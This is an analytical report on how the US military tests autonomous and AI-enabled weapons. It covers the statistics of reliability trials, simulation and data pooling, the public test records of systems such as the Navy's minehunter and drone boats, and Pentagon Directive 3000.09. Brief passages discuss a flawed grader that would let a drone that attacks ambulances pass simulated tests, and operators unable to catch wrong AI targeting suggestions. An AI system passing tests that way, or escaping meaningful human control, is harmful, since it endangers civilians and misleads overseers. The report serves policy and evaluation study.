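The trials also have to match the conditions of use. Short trials would have missed the Patriot's clock error, however many were run, because the error mattered only after many hours of continuous running. An intelligent enemy makes this problem much worse. Suppose the drone always mistakes a bus for a tank when the bus has a certain pattern of shadows on its roof, and that this pattern appears in one engagement in 10,000. There is a 74 per cent chance that 2,995 random trials will never include it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every bus in a city. The test result would still be correct for ordinary conditions, but the drone would no longer be operating in them.

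If an independent opposing team finds no such pattern, testers can't use the formula to calculate a confidence level from that result, because nobody knows how the team's search compares with the enemy's.

Retraining changes the weapon, so testers have to start counting trials again. If the developers retrained the drone's model every month and testers repeated the full test each time, they would need 35,940 flawless trials a year. The count also restarts when developers retrain the model to fix a fault. For example, if testers plan 4,742 trials with one failure allowed, and the failure comes at trial 3,000, they can complete the test with 1,742 more successes as long as the developers leave the fault alone. If the developers retrain the model to remove it, the 3,000 trials no longer count, which gives developers who are short of time a reason to leave a known fault in place.

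Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Some future weapons may also keep learning in the field, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that test results for such weapons describe them only as they were when tested.

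### When the standard is much higher

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about far stricter standards, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for equipment on airliners. They calculated that, for someone who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 flawless hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion flawless hours would require observing a billion flawless hours first.

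Finding and repairing faults gets slower as software improves, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini found in the test record of one command and control system that total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. Extrapolating from the faults already repaired did not help either. For one experimental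 program, the trend implied 23 repairs before the software was reliable enough, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

A standard of one error in 1,000 may still be reachable despite these results, but the right standard depends on how often the weapon could make a mistake. Patriot batteries in 2003 could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so an error rate of one in 1,000 observations would have been catastrophic. Showing that the error rate is no more than one in a million takes about three million trials without an error.

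Later writers have disagreed about what follows. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main argument but denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical. They described some safety engineers who reject failure probabilities for software because they think these waste resources and tempt people to delude themselves. An opposing camp argues that software should be certified without proof that it meets the aviation standard, because such proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini replied that any argument over which methods make accidents rarer is already about probabilities.

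Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, wrote in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

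### Designed experiments

A designed experiment varies many conditions at once in a planned pattern, so every trial gives information about all of them. Suppose the Army wants to know how seven conditions affect the drone, each with two settings, such as day or night, desert or town, and netting or none. Testing every combination once would take 128 flights. A standard design covers the seven conditions in 16 flights, with each setting appearing in eight of them. Testers can then compare the eight night flights with the eight day flights, and use the same 16 flights to compare desert with town.

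However, 16 flights can't separate the effects of every combination of conditions. If the drone does badly only when it meets netting at night, the results may fit another pair of conditions equally well, and testers will need more flights to find out which pair is responsible. The method also works best with measurements, such as the distance at which the drone first recognises a tank. If the drone makes one error in 1,000 engagements, 16 yes-or-no results will almost certainly all be successes, and testers will learn nothing about how the conditions affect its errors.

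Designed experiments therefore help testers find the conditions under which a weapon performs worse, but they don't remove the need for 2,995 trials to establish a rare error rate. DOT&E still advocates them as a way to learn as much as possible from scarce resources. They are especially useful for autonomous weapons because testers can't try every combination of conditions. Thirty conditions with two settings each make more than a billion combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions.

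### Simulation

A computer can run the drone's software through a million simulated engagements without flying the drone. This works particularly well for decisions that are rare in practice. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their standard, but one receiving a single input a day could meet it in 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems could be tested that quickly, partly because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

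The price is that the simulator has to be right. Suppose the drone makes no errors in situations that the simulator reproduces well, but 1 per cent of real engagements are unlike anything in it, and there the drone is wrong 20 per cent of the time:

Error rate in use = (0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 0.20) = 0.002

This is twice the permitted rate, and a million more simulated engagements would not reveal it. Testers have to check the simulator against live trials. By the zero-failure formula, they would need 299 live engagements without a mismatch to show that the simulator faithfully reproduces at least 99 per cent of real engagements.

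Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong. If that program counts an attack on an ambulance as a success, a drone that attacks ambulances can still pass a million trials.

Checking a simulator costs money that programmes don't always set aside. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan, which sets out a programme's whole testing strategy, because both lacked the resources to check and accredit the simulations that the evaluation needed. Accreditation also takes time, and it held up the F-35's simulator trials for years.

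DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, calls for investment in a "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems. Testers would run a weapon's actual software or computer inside a simulated battlefield. The office reported that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. A synthetic range for autonomous weapons would need models of enemy tricks as well as enemy equipment. Tricks are harder to model validly because the enemy may not have invented them yet.

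The Department of Defense's guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends simulators that the government owns, so that a developer doesn't control the test of its own product. The government may have to negotiate for the right to use the weapon's software in these simulators.

### Pooling data from earlier versions

Bayesian methods let testers start with what they already believe about a weapon and update that belief with each trial. Suppose an earlier version of the drone completed 2,000 flawless engagements. The testers think the new version is similar but not identical, so they count each old trial as half a new one. The old data then count as 1,000 trials, so the new version needs about 2,000 instead of 2,995.

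However, the answer depends on how much weight testers give the old trials. At full weight, the new version needs about 1,000 trials. At zero weight, it needs as many as if the old trials had never been run. No formula gives the right weight, and a programme office that wants to finish will prefer a high one. With a learned model, a small change in the training data can produce a large change in behaviour, so a high weight is hard to justify unless testers have compared the two versions on the same images.

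A good record with earlier versions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four good versions of the drone, that is 5/6, which leaves a one-in-six chance that the fifth is not good enough. They also showed that when tests are short compared with the goal, the conclusion depends nearly entirely on the starting belief. An evaluator can conclude after 1,000 hours that a system will probably run for a million hours only if they essentially believed it beforehand.

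Testers can also pool different kinds of evidence about a single version. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), Seif, Sonanis and colleagues proposed combining developers' data, simulations and field trials. In their example, a program that found people and vehicles in drone video made most of its errors near the edges of the picture, so live trials could concentrate on targets there. Developers often treat their data as proprietary, so Seif and colleagues suggested that they at least share summaries. One co-author worked at the testing office, which also favours combining data from separate tests. The paper doesn't calculate how many live trials its general approach would save.

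### Limits on where the weapon may act

The Army can also reduce the number of trials by keeping the drone away from places where it could do the most harm. The rate of wrong attacks is the share of vehicles that are civilian multiplied by the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle when it meets one. In a town where half the vehicles are civilian, that chance must be no more than 0.2 per cent to meet the standard of one in 1,000:

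0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001

Showing this takes 1,497 flawless trials with civilian vehicles. In a remote military area where only one vehicle in 50 is civilian, the drone could attack 5 per cent of them and still meet the standard:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

Showing that takes only 59 trials, so a simple program that stops the drone from firing outside the area would save more than 1,400.

One drawback is that the drone can't fight in towns. Another is that the calculation depends on the number of civilians staying low. If refugees begin driving through the area and half the vehicles there are civilian, the drone will attack the wrong target 25 times in 1,000. The average meets the standard only because few civilians stray into the area. Each one who does faces a 5 per cent chance of attack, compared with 0.2 per cent for a driver in the town.

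The limiting program needs testing too. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the required safety reviews, the analysts found that the protection meant to keep it within safe flying limits was inadequate, and that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a person might be unsafe. Their work led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

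### Monitoring after fielding

The Department of Defense expects that autonomous systems will probably need testing after they enter service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. Its guidebook recommends recording how the systems perform, repeating realistic trials, and having teams look for weaknesses. This testing takes staff and money for as long as the weapon is in use, and it can interrupt operations.

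Only use in service can sample the engagements the weapon will actually face, including whatever the enemy does, but errors in service have real consequences. Suppose the drone's true error rate is one in 200, five times the permitted rate. Its first 100 engagements would have a 61 per cent chance of including no errors, so commanders could easily conclude that it was safe and send out many more.

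Fielding the drone in stages would reduce the harm, but someone would still have to establish what it hit in each engagement. If investigators can do that for only one engagement in ten, collecting 2,995 confirmed successes would take about 30,000 engagements, and the drone may have erred more often in the ones they couldn't check.

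## What have tests of unmanned and AI-enabled weapons found so far?

Published tests of unmanned weapons have mostly found broken machinery, lost radio links and unreliable software. They provide almost no evidence about how well a machine chooses targets, because in most of them a person chose the targets. Only one of the ten entries in the table below, an uncrewed minesweeping boat, has a report from an initial operational test, and the testing office judged the boat unsuitable.

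The rest have appeared mainly in developmental tests, demonstrations and experiments. A demonstration shows that a system can do something, often once and with the manufacturer's help. In an experiment, troops try out equipment to learn how they might use it. Both can expose faults, but neither has to produce enough realistic data to judge the system. An "operational demonstration", like the one that exposed the IVAS headset's problems, is stricter.

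| System | Kind of trial | What it does for itself | Learned software? | Public independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Minehunting System | Developmental tests at sea | Follows a search route | None described | Would be neither effective nor suitable |
| Minesweeping boat | Initial operational test | Not described | None described | Not suitable |
| MQ-25 tanker drone | Prototype flights | Flies under a remote pilot's command | None described | None |
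| MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone | Combined developmental and operational tests | Not described | None described | None |
| LRASM anti-ship missile | Operational test, unfinished | Finds and identifies its target after launch | Not stated | None |
| Air launched effects | Operational demonstration, cancelled | Would share out tasks within a swarm | Not stated | None |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Demonstrations | Flies semi-autonomously | Not stated | None |
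| Navy drone boats | Navy trials | Steers, to an unclear extent | Not stated | None |
| Project Sandhills robots | Experiment | Varies, but a person authorises the turret's shots | Not stated | None |
| Maven targeting software | None reported by the testing office | Suggests targets to people | Yes | None |

### The Remote Minehunting System

The Navy's Remote Minehunting System, begun in 1993, has the fullest public record. A Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, would stay outside the minefield and launch a diesel-powered vehicle that ran mostly submerged and towed a sonar. According to DOT&E's *FY15 Navy Programs*, the vehicle could search on its own beyond the ship's horizon but did not decide what was a mine. It stored its sonar data on a removable drive, and sailors reviewed the data once the vehicle was back on board. A different system then destroyed the mines.

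The Navy wanted the vehicle to run an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission. The Navy and the testing office disagreed for years about how close the vehicle was to that figure.

| Vehicle version | Navy's estimate (hours) | DOT&E's estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, in 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, in late 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, in summer 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

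Both 2013 figures came from the same tests. The Navy's operating time included hours that sailors spent analysing data while the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. The Navy also left out several failures that stopped missions. DOT&E was lenient in one respect, counting only failures that the ship's crew could not fully repair without outside help.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to what a commander could expect. If failures occur at a steady average rate, the chance of finishing a 24-hour mission is *e* raised to the power of minus 24 divided by the average time between failures:

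Navy's 2013 figure: *e*^(−24/192.5) = 88%

DOT&E's 2013 figure: *e*^(−24/31.3) = 46%

The Navy had already decided it could skip the last phase of its reliability improvements. It also concluded that the vehicle was reliable enough to meet a condition for restarting production.

From April to August 2015, the Navy ran a last developmental test before the planned operational one, using four vehicles aboard the USS Independence. The crew launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. The other six times, a support craft had to tow the vehicle to port. The ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the pace the Navy had planned. At that pace, the Navy would have needed all the vehicles it planned to buy for 24 sets of equipment to search the area it had expected one ship to cover. Shore maintenance staff worked more than 4,000 hours to support about 108 hours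 of minehunting.

Many of the faults were mechanical, including failures in the hydraulics, a mast latch and the fuel system. The radio links were also poor. Once, the crew lost contact with a vehicle during a launch and could neither finish the launch nor bring the vehicle back inside, so the ship returned to port with it hanging from the crane. The Navy also disclosed that the sonar trailed to one side of the vehicle instead of straight behind it, so the pair behaved like a minesweeper and were more likely to snag a mine's mooring cable.

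The sonar reported too many harmless objects as possible mines. Sailors could weed out most of them by searching an area several times, but this did not work in all conditions, and the Navy had based its timetable on a single search. The software that merged repeated sightings sometimes listed one mine as several, so the ship made extra attack runs on mines it had already dealt with.

In August 2015, DOT&E warned the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer that the programme was unlikely to produce an effective and suitable system without a fundamental change. Senators John McCain and Jack Reed, who led the Senate Armed Services Committee, repeated the warning in a letter. According to USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015), they cited DOT&E's finding that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". The Navy agreed that the vehicles failed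 too often but thought they could still accomplish their missions.

The final figures did not support the Navy. Over three test periods in 2014 and 2015, the system ran for 568 hours and the vehicle had 25 serious failures, or one every 22.7 hours. The 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 to 30 hours, so bad luck can't plausibly explain the shortfall from the required 75 hours.

In response to the senators' letter, the Navy ordered an independent review, and it cancelled the programme in early 2016. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, maintained that the vehicle was still the most advanced system for the Navy's minehunting needs (USNI News, *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs*, 2016). The Navy, however, concluded that relying on measurements from shore-based tests had made the vehicle seem more mature than it was and had led the Navy to send it to sea too early, according to DOT&E's *FY16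 Navy Programs*.

DOT&E concluded that the system would be neither effective nor suitable in combat, but it based that conclusion mainly on developmental tests. The Navy had abandoned an initial operational test in 2007 and cancelled the programme before holding another. The minehunter was one of the three programmes whose operational tests DOT&E had suggested skipping in fiscal 2014.

The testing office was right about the minehunter's reliability, but the Navy took nearly nine years after the failed 2007 test to give up on the system. An independent count of failures was useful even when both sides had the same data. Testers of an autonomous weapon will face harder arguments about what counts as a failure. A vehicle that stops moving has clearly failed, but a programme office and a tester could disagree about whether an attack on a farm truck carrying ammunition was an error.

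### The boats that replaced it

The Navy now relies on uncrewed surface boats for much of this work. One version tows a sonar, and another sets off mines by imitating a ship's magnetic field and noise. DOT&E reported on the minesweeping version's initial operational test in June 2022 and said in its fiscal 2025 report that the boat is still unsuitable.

DOT&E has not determined whether the Navy's whole package of minehunting equipment is effective. In fiscal 2016 the Navy fielded two parts of it, both carried by helicopters, without an initial operational test, and the programme office doesn't intend to evaluate them now. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the package, together with other equipment, met the Navy's needs in the Middle East and could replace its older minehunting ships there. The Navy has seen the equipment in service and may be right, but DOT&E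 found the Navy's data insufficient to check this.

### Uncrewed aircraft and a missile

The MQ-25 is a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft in flight. It will be the first uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft to operate regularly from American carriers, though it is not a weapon and a pilot on the ship commands it from a console. The Navy had planned to decide whether to start production using an operational assessment that included trials at sea. In December 2022, it decided to use data from prototype flights between 2019 and 2021 instead.

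DOT&E considered those flights inadequate. Boeing owned and flew the prototype, which had a different fuel system, internal structure and communications from the Navy's aircraft. Boeing's ground station was also different from the one the fleet will use. The flights were not planned as an operational assessment, and no one from DOT&E watched them. The Navy received its first proper test aircraft in May 2025, and DOT&E said there was still too little data to evaluate it. The office wants an assessment that includes flights from a carrier before the Navy declares the drone ready for service.

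The Navy put the MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance drone, into service without an initial operational test. DOT&E refused to approve the test planned for January 2023 because faults in the equipment for intercepting signals made realistic trials impossible. The Navy declared the Triton ready for initial operations that July and has since fielded five more configurations. The Navy has not shown a reliable way to collect the intercepted data, which is the drone's main purpose. DOT&E also doubts that the configuration declared ready in 2023 is reliable enough for the planned pace of flying.

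Of the fielded weapons in this record, LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, comes closest to choosing a target. After launch from a bomber or fighter, it flies to a set point by satellite navigation, then uses its own sensors to find, identify and home in on its target. The Navy fielded the current version in November 2023, before finishing its initial operational test. In March 2025, fighters launched seven missiles at a moving target at sea, in a more demanding scenario than in earlier trials. DOT&E's public entry doesn't give the number of hits, and DOT&E has promised a classified report in fiscal 2026.

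Up to then, the live trials had taken place in benign weather and against limited threats, so the Navy was relying on simulation for harder conditions. It had not yet accredited the simulation. An attempt in July 2024 to test the missile with a live warhead had failed to collect the data testers needed. The public therefore has no evidence, favorable or unfavorable, about how often the missile picks the right ship.

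The Army's air launched effects were much more ambitious. They were to be small drones, released from aircraft, that could act as decoys or find, jam or attack enemy air defences. If a swarm lost a drone, the others would redistribute its tasks without an operator stepping in. The first prototypes had only decoy and reconnaissance payloads. The Army scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. In July 2025, after the Army moved the programme to a route for urgent purchases, DOT&E took it off the oversight list. The public therefore has no test results to compare with the Army's plans for the swarm.

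The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters, are on the oversight list but have no entry in the fiscal 2025 report. The Navy's extra-large undersea drone and small uncrewed surface vessel also have no entry. Two designs of the Air Force aircraft are flying, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* that Anduril emphasised the semi-autonomous piloting of its aircraft on its first flight.

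Their trials became more realistic during 2026. In September the General Atomics drone was flying in formation with crewed fighters, but proper teaming trials had not yet begun (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The Air Force also planned to use the drones in a large exercise for the first time, which *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) called a completely new opportunity to test them with crewed aircraft. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) described a demonstration in which the Air Force controlled Anduril's drone from an F-22 in flight.

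The General Atomics drone then fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition…* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was digital. A launch like this can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not whether the drone would recognise a real enemy among other aircraft, a task at which the Patriot failed in 2003.

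### Drone boats and ground robots

In July 2025 two autonomous boats from competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided during a Navy test off California. One had stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, the other hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test weeks earlier, an accident involving another BlackSea boat had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water. Reuters revealed both accidents in a report that cited a dozen people familiar with the programme and was carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

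The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a drone boat approaching a stalled one at high speed, hitting a wave and riding over the stalled boat's bow. The video can't show why the moving boat didn't turn. It might not have detected the stalled boat, its software might have chosen a bad route, or it might have missed a command. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the Navy's recent setbacks to software problems, communication failures and human error.

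Tests are meant partly to expose accidents like these, and two accidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many hours the boats had run. But the Navy was preparing to spend heavily on such boats without an independent assessment to guide it. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* put the funding for autonomous vessels in that year's main domestic policy bill at nearly $5 billion.

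The Army's Project Sandhills 2.0, held at Fort Bragg in August 2026, was an experiment in breaching obstacles with robots. It used autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and an anti-drone turret that fired only when a person authorised it. Soldiers flew small drones, and both they and the companies involved gave feedback. In *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the Army plans to assess a unit with breaching robots in early 2027 and wants to buy and field several kinds of autonomous equipment, including weapons, by fiscal 2028.

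That schedule leaves little time to turn soldiers' impressions into measurements. Soldiers can say whether a robot was useful, but this kind of experiment won't establish how often the robot mistakes a parked car for an obstacle or how it behaves when an enemy jams its radio.

### Maven and the September 2026 hearing

Maven began as a Pentagon project that used trained image-recognition software to find objects in drone video. The military now uses it to help identify possible targets from many kinds of intelligence. People decide whether to strike, so Maven isn't an autonomous weapon, but its suggestions can influence which places they strike.

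The latest annual report from the testing office, DOT&E, gives no verdict on Maven, which was not on the office's oversight list at the end of September 2025. Other organisations may have tested Maven, and some results may be secret. DOT&E's own work on AI is mostly about methods. In fiscal 2025 its threat-intelligence team studied 38 projects in AI-enabled electronic warfare, which covers jamming and detecting radio signals. The team wrote 19 reports, which are meant to help others model and test such systems and are not findings about a weapon.

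On 16 September 2026 Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony from Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, and she doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

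Hawley had a similar concern about Patriot crews. But the evidence here is testimony rather than test results, and speed can also help, for example by leaving an analyst more time for doubtful cases. Testers could measure whether it helps with Maven. They could plant false targets in an exercise, have one group of analysts use the software and another work without it, and count how many false targets each group approved.

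A deadly strike on a school in Iran earlier in 2026 had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, but the use of AI in that war doesn't establish that it contributed to the strike. Human error, old intelligence or a weapon that went off course could each have caused it, and only an investigation with access to the targeting records could determine the cause.

### Perception, autonomy or ordinary breakdowns?

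Tests have found ordinary breakdowns most often. In the minehunter's 2015 sea test, the vehicle accounted for 15 of the system's 17 serious failures. Faulty communications added to the minehunter's problems and contributed to the Navy's setbacks with drone boats. Problems with perception are the second most common. The minehunter's sonar reported too many harmless objects, and the Triton's equipment for intercepting signals has delayed the drone's operational test for years.

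The public findings include no confirmed case in which a machine itself chose the wrong target. This is weak evidence that the machines select targets well, because a test can't reveal a fault in target selection if the machine breaks down first or a person selects the target. The minehunter actively hunted for only 94 hours during nearly five months of testing, and sailors decided which objects were mines. The Army cancelled its swarm's demonstration, and LRASM's results are classified.

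If a vehicle keeps losing contact with its ship, designers also have a reason to make it more autonomous, which gives testers more decisions to check.

Breakdowns limit how much testers can learn about those decisions. If an autonomous weapon met one vehicle an hour and failed as often as the minehunter did, it would break down about 130 times during the 2,995 trials needed to show an error rate of one in 1,000.

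## What must be tested before the United States fields an autonomous weapon?

Before the American military fields an autonomous weapon, it must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. An autonomous weapon meant for attack normally also needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Neither of the two main sets of rules gives an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of trials.

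The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to what a programme has to do.

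### Which weapons count

If the Army wants to buy the drone that hunts tanks, the programme office first has to decide whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the operator picks out a particular column of enemy tanks on a screen and sends the drone to destroy it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it does the tracking, timing and homing itself. If the operator instead tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

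A weapon's class can depend on the tactics used to fire it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it in a way that makes it likely to detect only the targets they chose. The same missile could lock onto a ship nobody had chosen if other ships sailed into its sensor's view, so a tester would want to know how often that happens.

Both classes need realistic tests, but only autonomous weapons need the senior officials' approval. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, cyber weapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon. It probably does not cover the Maven targeting software either, since Maven suggests targets to people and fires nothing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when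 to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated but would keep their basic structure.

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version. People often believe otherwise, and a Pentagon official encouraged this belief in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive an operator had "always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomy. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could presumably do that when deciding where and when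 to launch the drone. The drone might then choose its targets alone, and the tests would have to show how well it does so.

### Approval before development

The Army would take its plans for the drone to the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design limits the drone to the time and area the commander intends, accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and has had a preliminary legal review. They also check that the test plan can establish the drone's reliability to a standard that reflects how bad a mistaken attack would be, so a drone that carries explosives should face stricter tests than one that carries a jammer.

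Looking at the design this early could prevent some of the problems Ding found in the Patriot and Aegis, where users and testers joined too late to change much. At this stage the Army could still add a control for calling off an attack without rebuilding anything.

It is difficult to decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. But it does not define "acceptable", and it leaves the research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Showing that an error rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about ten times as many flawless trials as showing that it is no higher than one in 100, so the choice of standard could affect the Army's budget and schedule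 more than anything else in the review.

### What the tests have to cover

The weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the drone, this should mean testing it against an opposing team that has nets, decoys and paint, and enough time to learn from its first attempts. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated and repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyber attack.

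If the drone can't finish an attack within its limits, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Testers could have a tank drive out of the permitted area just as the drone starts its attack, and jam the radio so that the drone can't reach an operator. The drone would fail the test if it continued the attack, even if it had recognised the tank accurately.

Tests of AI-enabled weapons must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software with new data, so that they can correct unwanted behaviour soon after it appears. However, each correction produces a version that the earlier tests didn't cover.

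These duties apply whichever procurement route a programme takes, and whether or not it is on the oversight list. This matters more since December 2025, when Congress excused some programmes from the usual initial operational test. If the drone were one of them, the directive would still require the Army to give it a realistic operational test, but the testing office could not insist on approving the plan first. The requirement would also come from Pentagon policy, which the department's leaders can change, rather than from law.

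### The manual for AI-enabled systems

The testing office issued more detailed instructions in December 2024. They add to the general rules on operational testing from the same year, known as Instruction 5000.98, which cover every kind of system. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, numbered 5000.101, concentrates on the data. It separates four sets:

| Data set | Who has it | Purpose |
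|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | To train the model, never to judge its operational performance |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | To check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | To find the finished model's abilities and limits |
| Independent test | Testers only | To judge the model on examples it has never met |

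The independent set must not share any examples with the other sets. It must represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions, and account for false or faulty inputs. For the tank recogniser, some photographs could be taken through a muddy lens. Under the manual, the set should also grow over time.

Testers must define what would make their test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the conditions in which troops will use the system. With these measures, testers could discover that a test set was nearly all open desert before the Army used the system in snow. Testers can choose other measures, and the manual sets no minimum score.

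Operational testing "must include" tests of the model together with the rest of the weapon and the people who use it, and "may include" tests of the model on its own. These priorities fit the record of older systems such as DCGS-A.

The manual's rules on operators clearly improve on how the Army tested the Patriot. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, recognise unexpected behaviour, and react in time to prevent harm. The manual also calls for measurements of operators' mental and physical responses, which questionnaires can't replace. Under these rules, testers of an automatic air defence system would have a strong reason to send friendly aircraft towards a battery and count how often the crew stopped a wrong shot.

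Test organisations also have to help write the contracts, so that they can obtain the training data, the trained model and details of how the developer trained it. That should prevent the long negotiations over data that have delayed Air Force testers. The test plan must state when, how and how often the developer trains the model, including whether it will be trained during the test. Planners must also allow for the fact that training twice on the same data may produce different models.

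After the test, the service's testers report under the same general rules as for any other weapon. The manual has no special reporting format for AI.

The largest gap is in what the manual covers. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the tank recogniser does. It excludes generative AI, including the language models behind many AI agents, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A drone that had learned to dodge missiles by practising in a simulator would therefore fall partly outside the manual. The directive would still require realistic tests, but the testers would have no binding procedure for judging the part that learned to dodge. The 2024 text says these kinds of AI will be added when the methods for testing them mature, but the Pentagon launched its Agent Network in 2026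 without waiting for those methods.

### Approval before fielding

After the tests, the Army needs three more signatures. The policy chief and the Vice Chairman sign again, and the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. They check that the drone was tested under realistic conditions, that operators can understand and switch off its functions, that someone will monitor it in service, and that lawyers have completed their review.

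These officials can stop the weapon, which the testing office cannot. For a weapon that fails the review, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." But these officials aren't independent in the way the testing director is. One of them runs acquisition, and no law requires them to send Congress their findings unedited. The testing office belongs to the working group that supports them, but it has no vote.

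"Fielding" means making a weapon available for real operations, even if it is officially a prototype. Including prototypes closes a loophole, since the Pentagon has often put them into service. Exercises and experiments don't count, so the Army could run trials like Project Sandhills without this approval.

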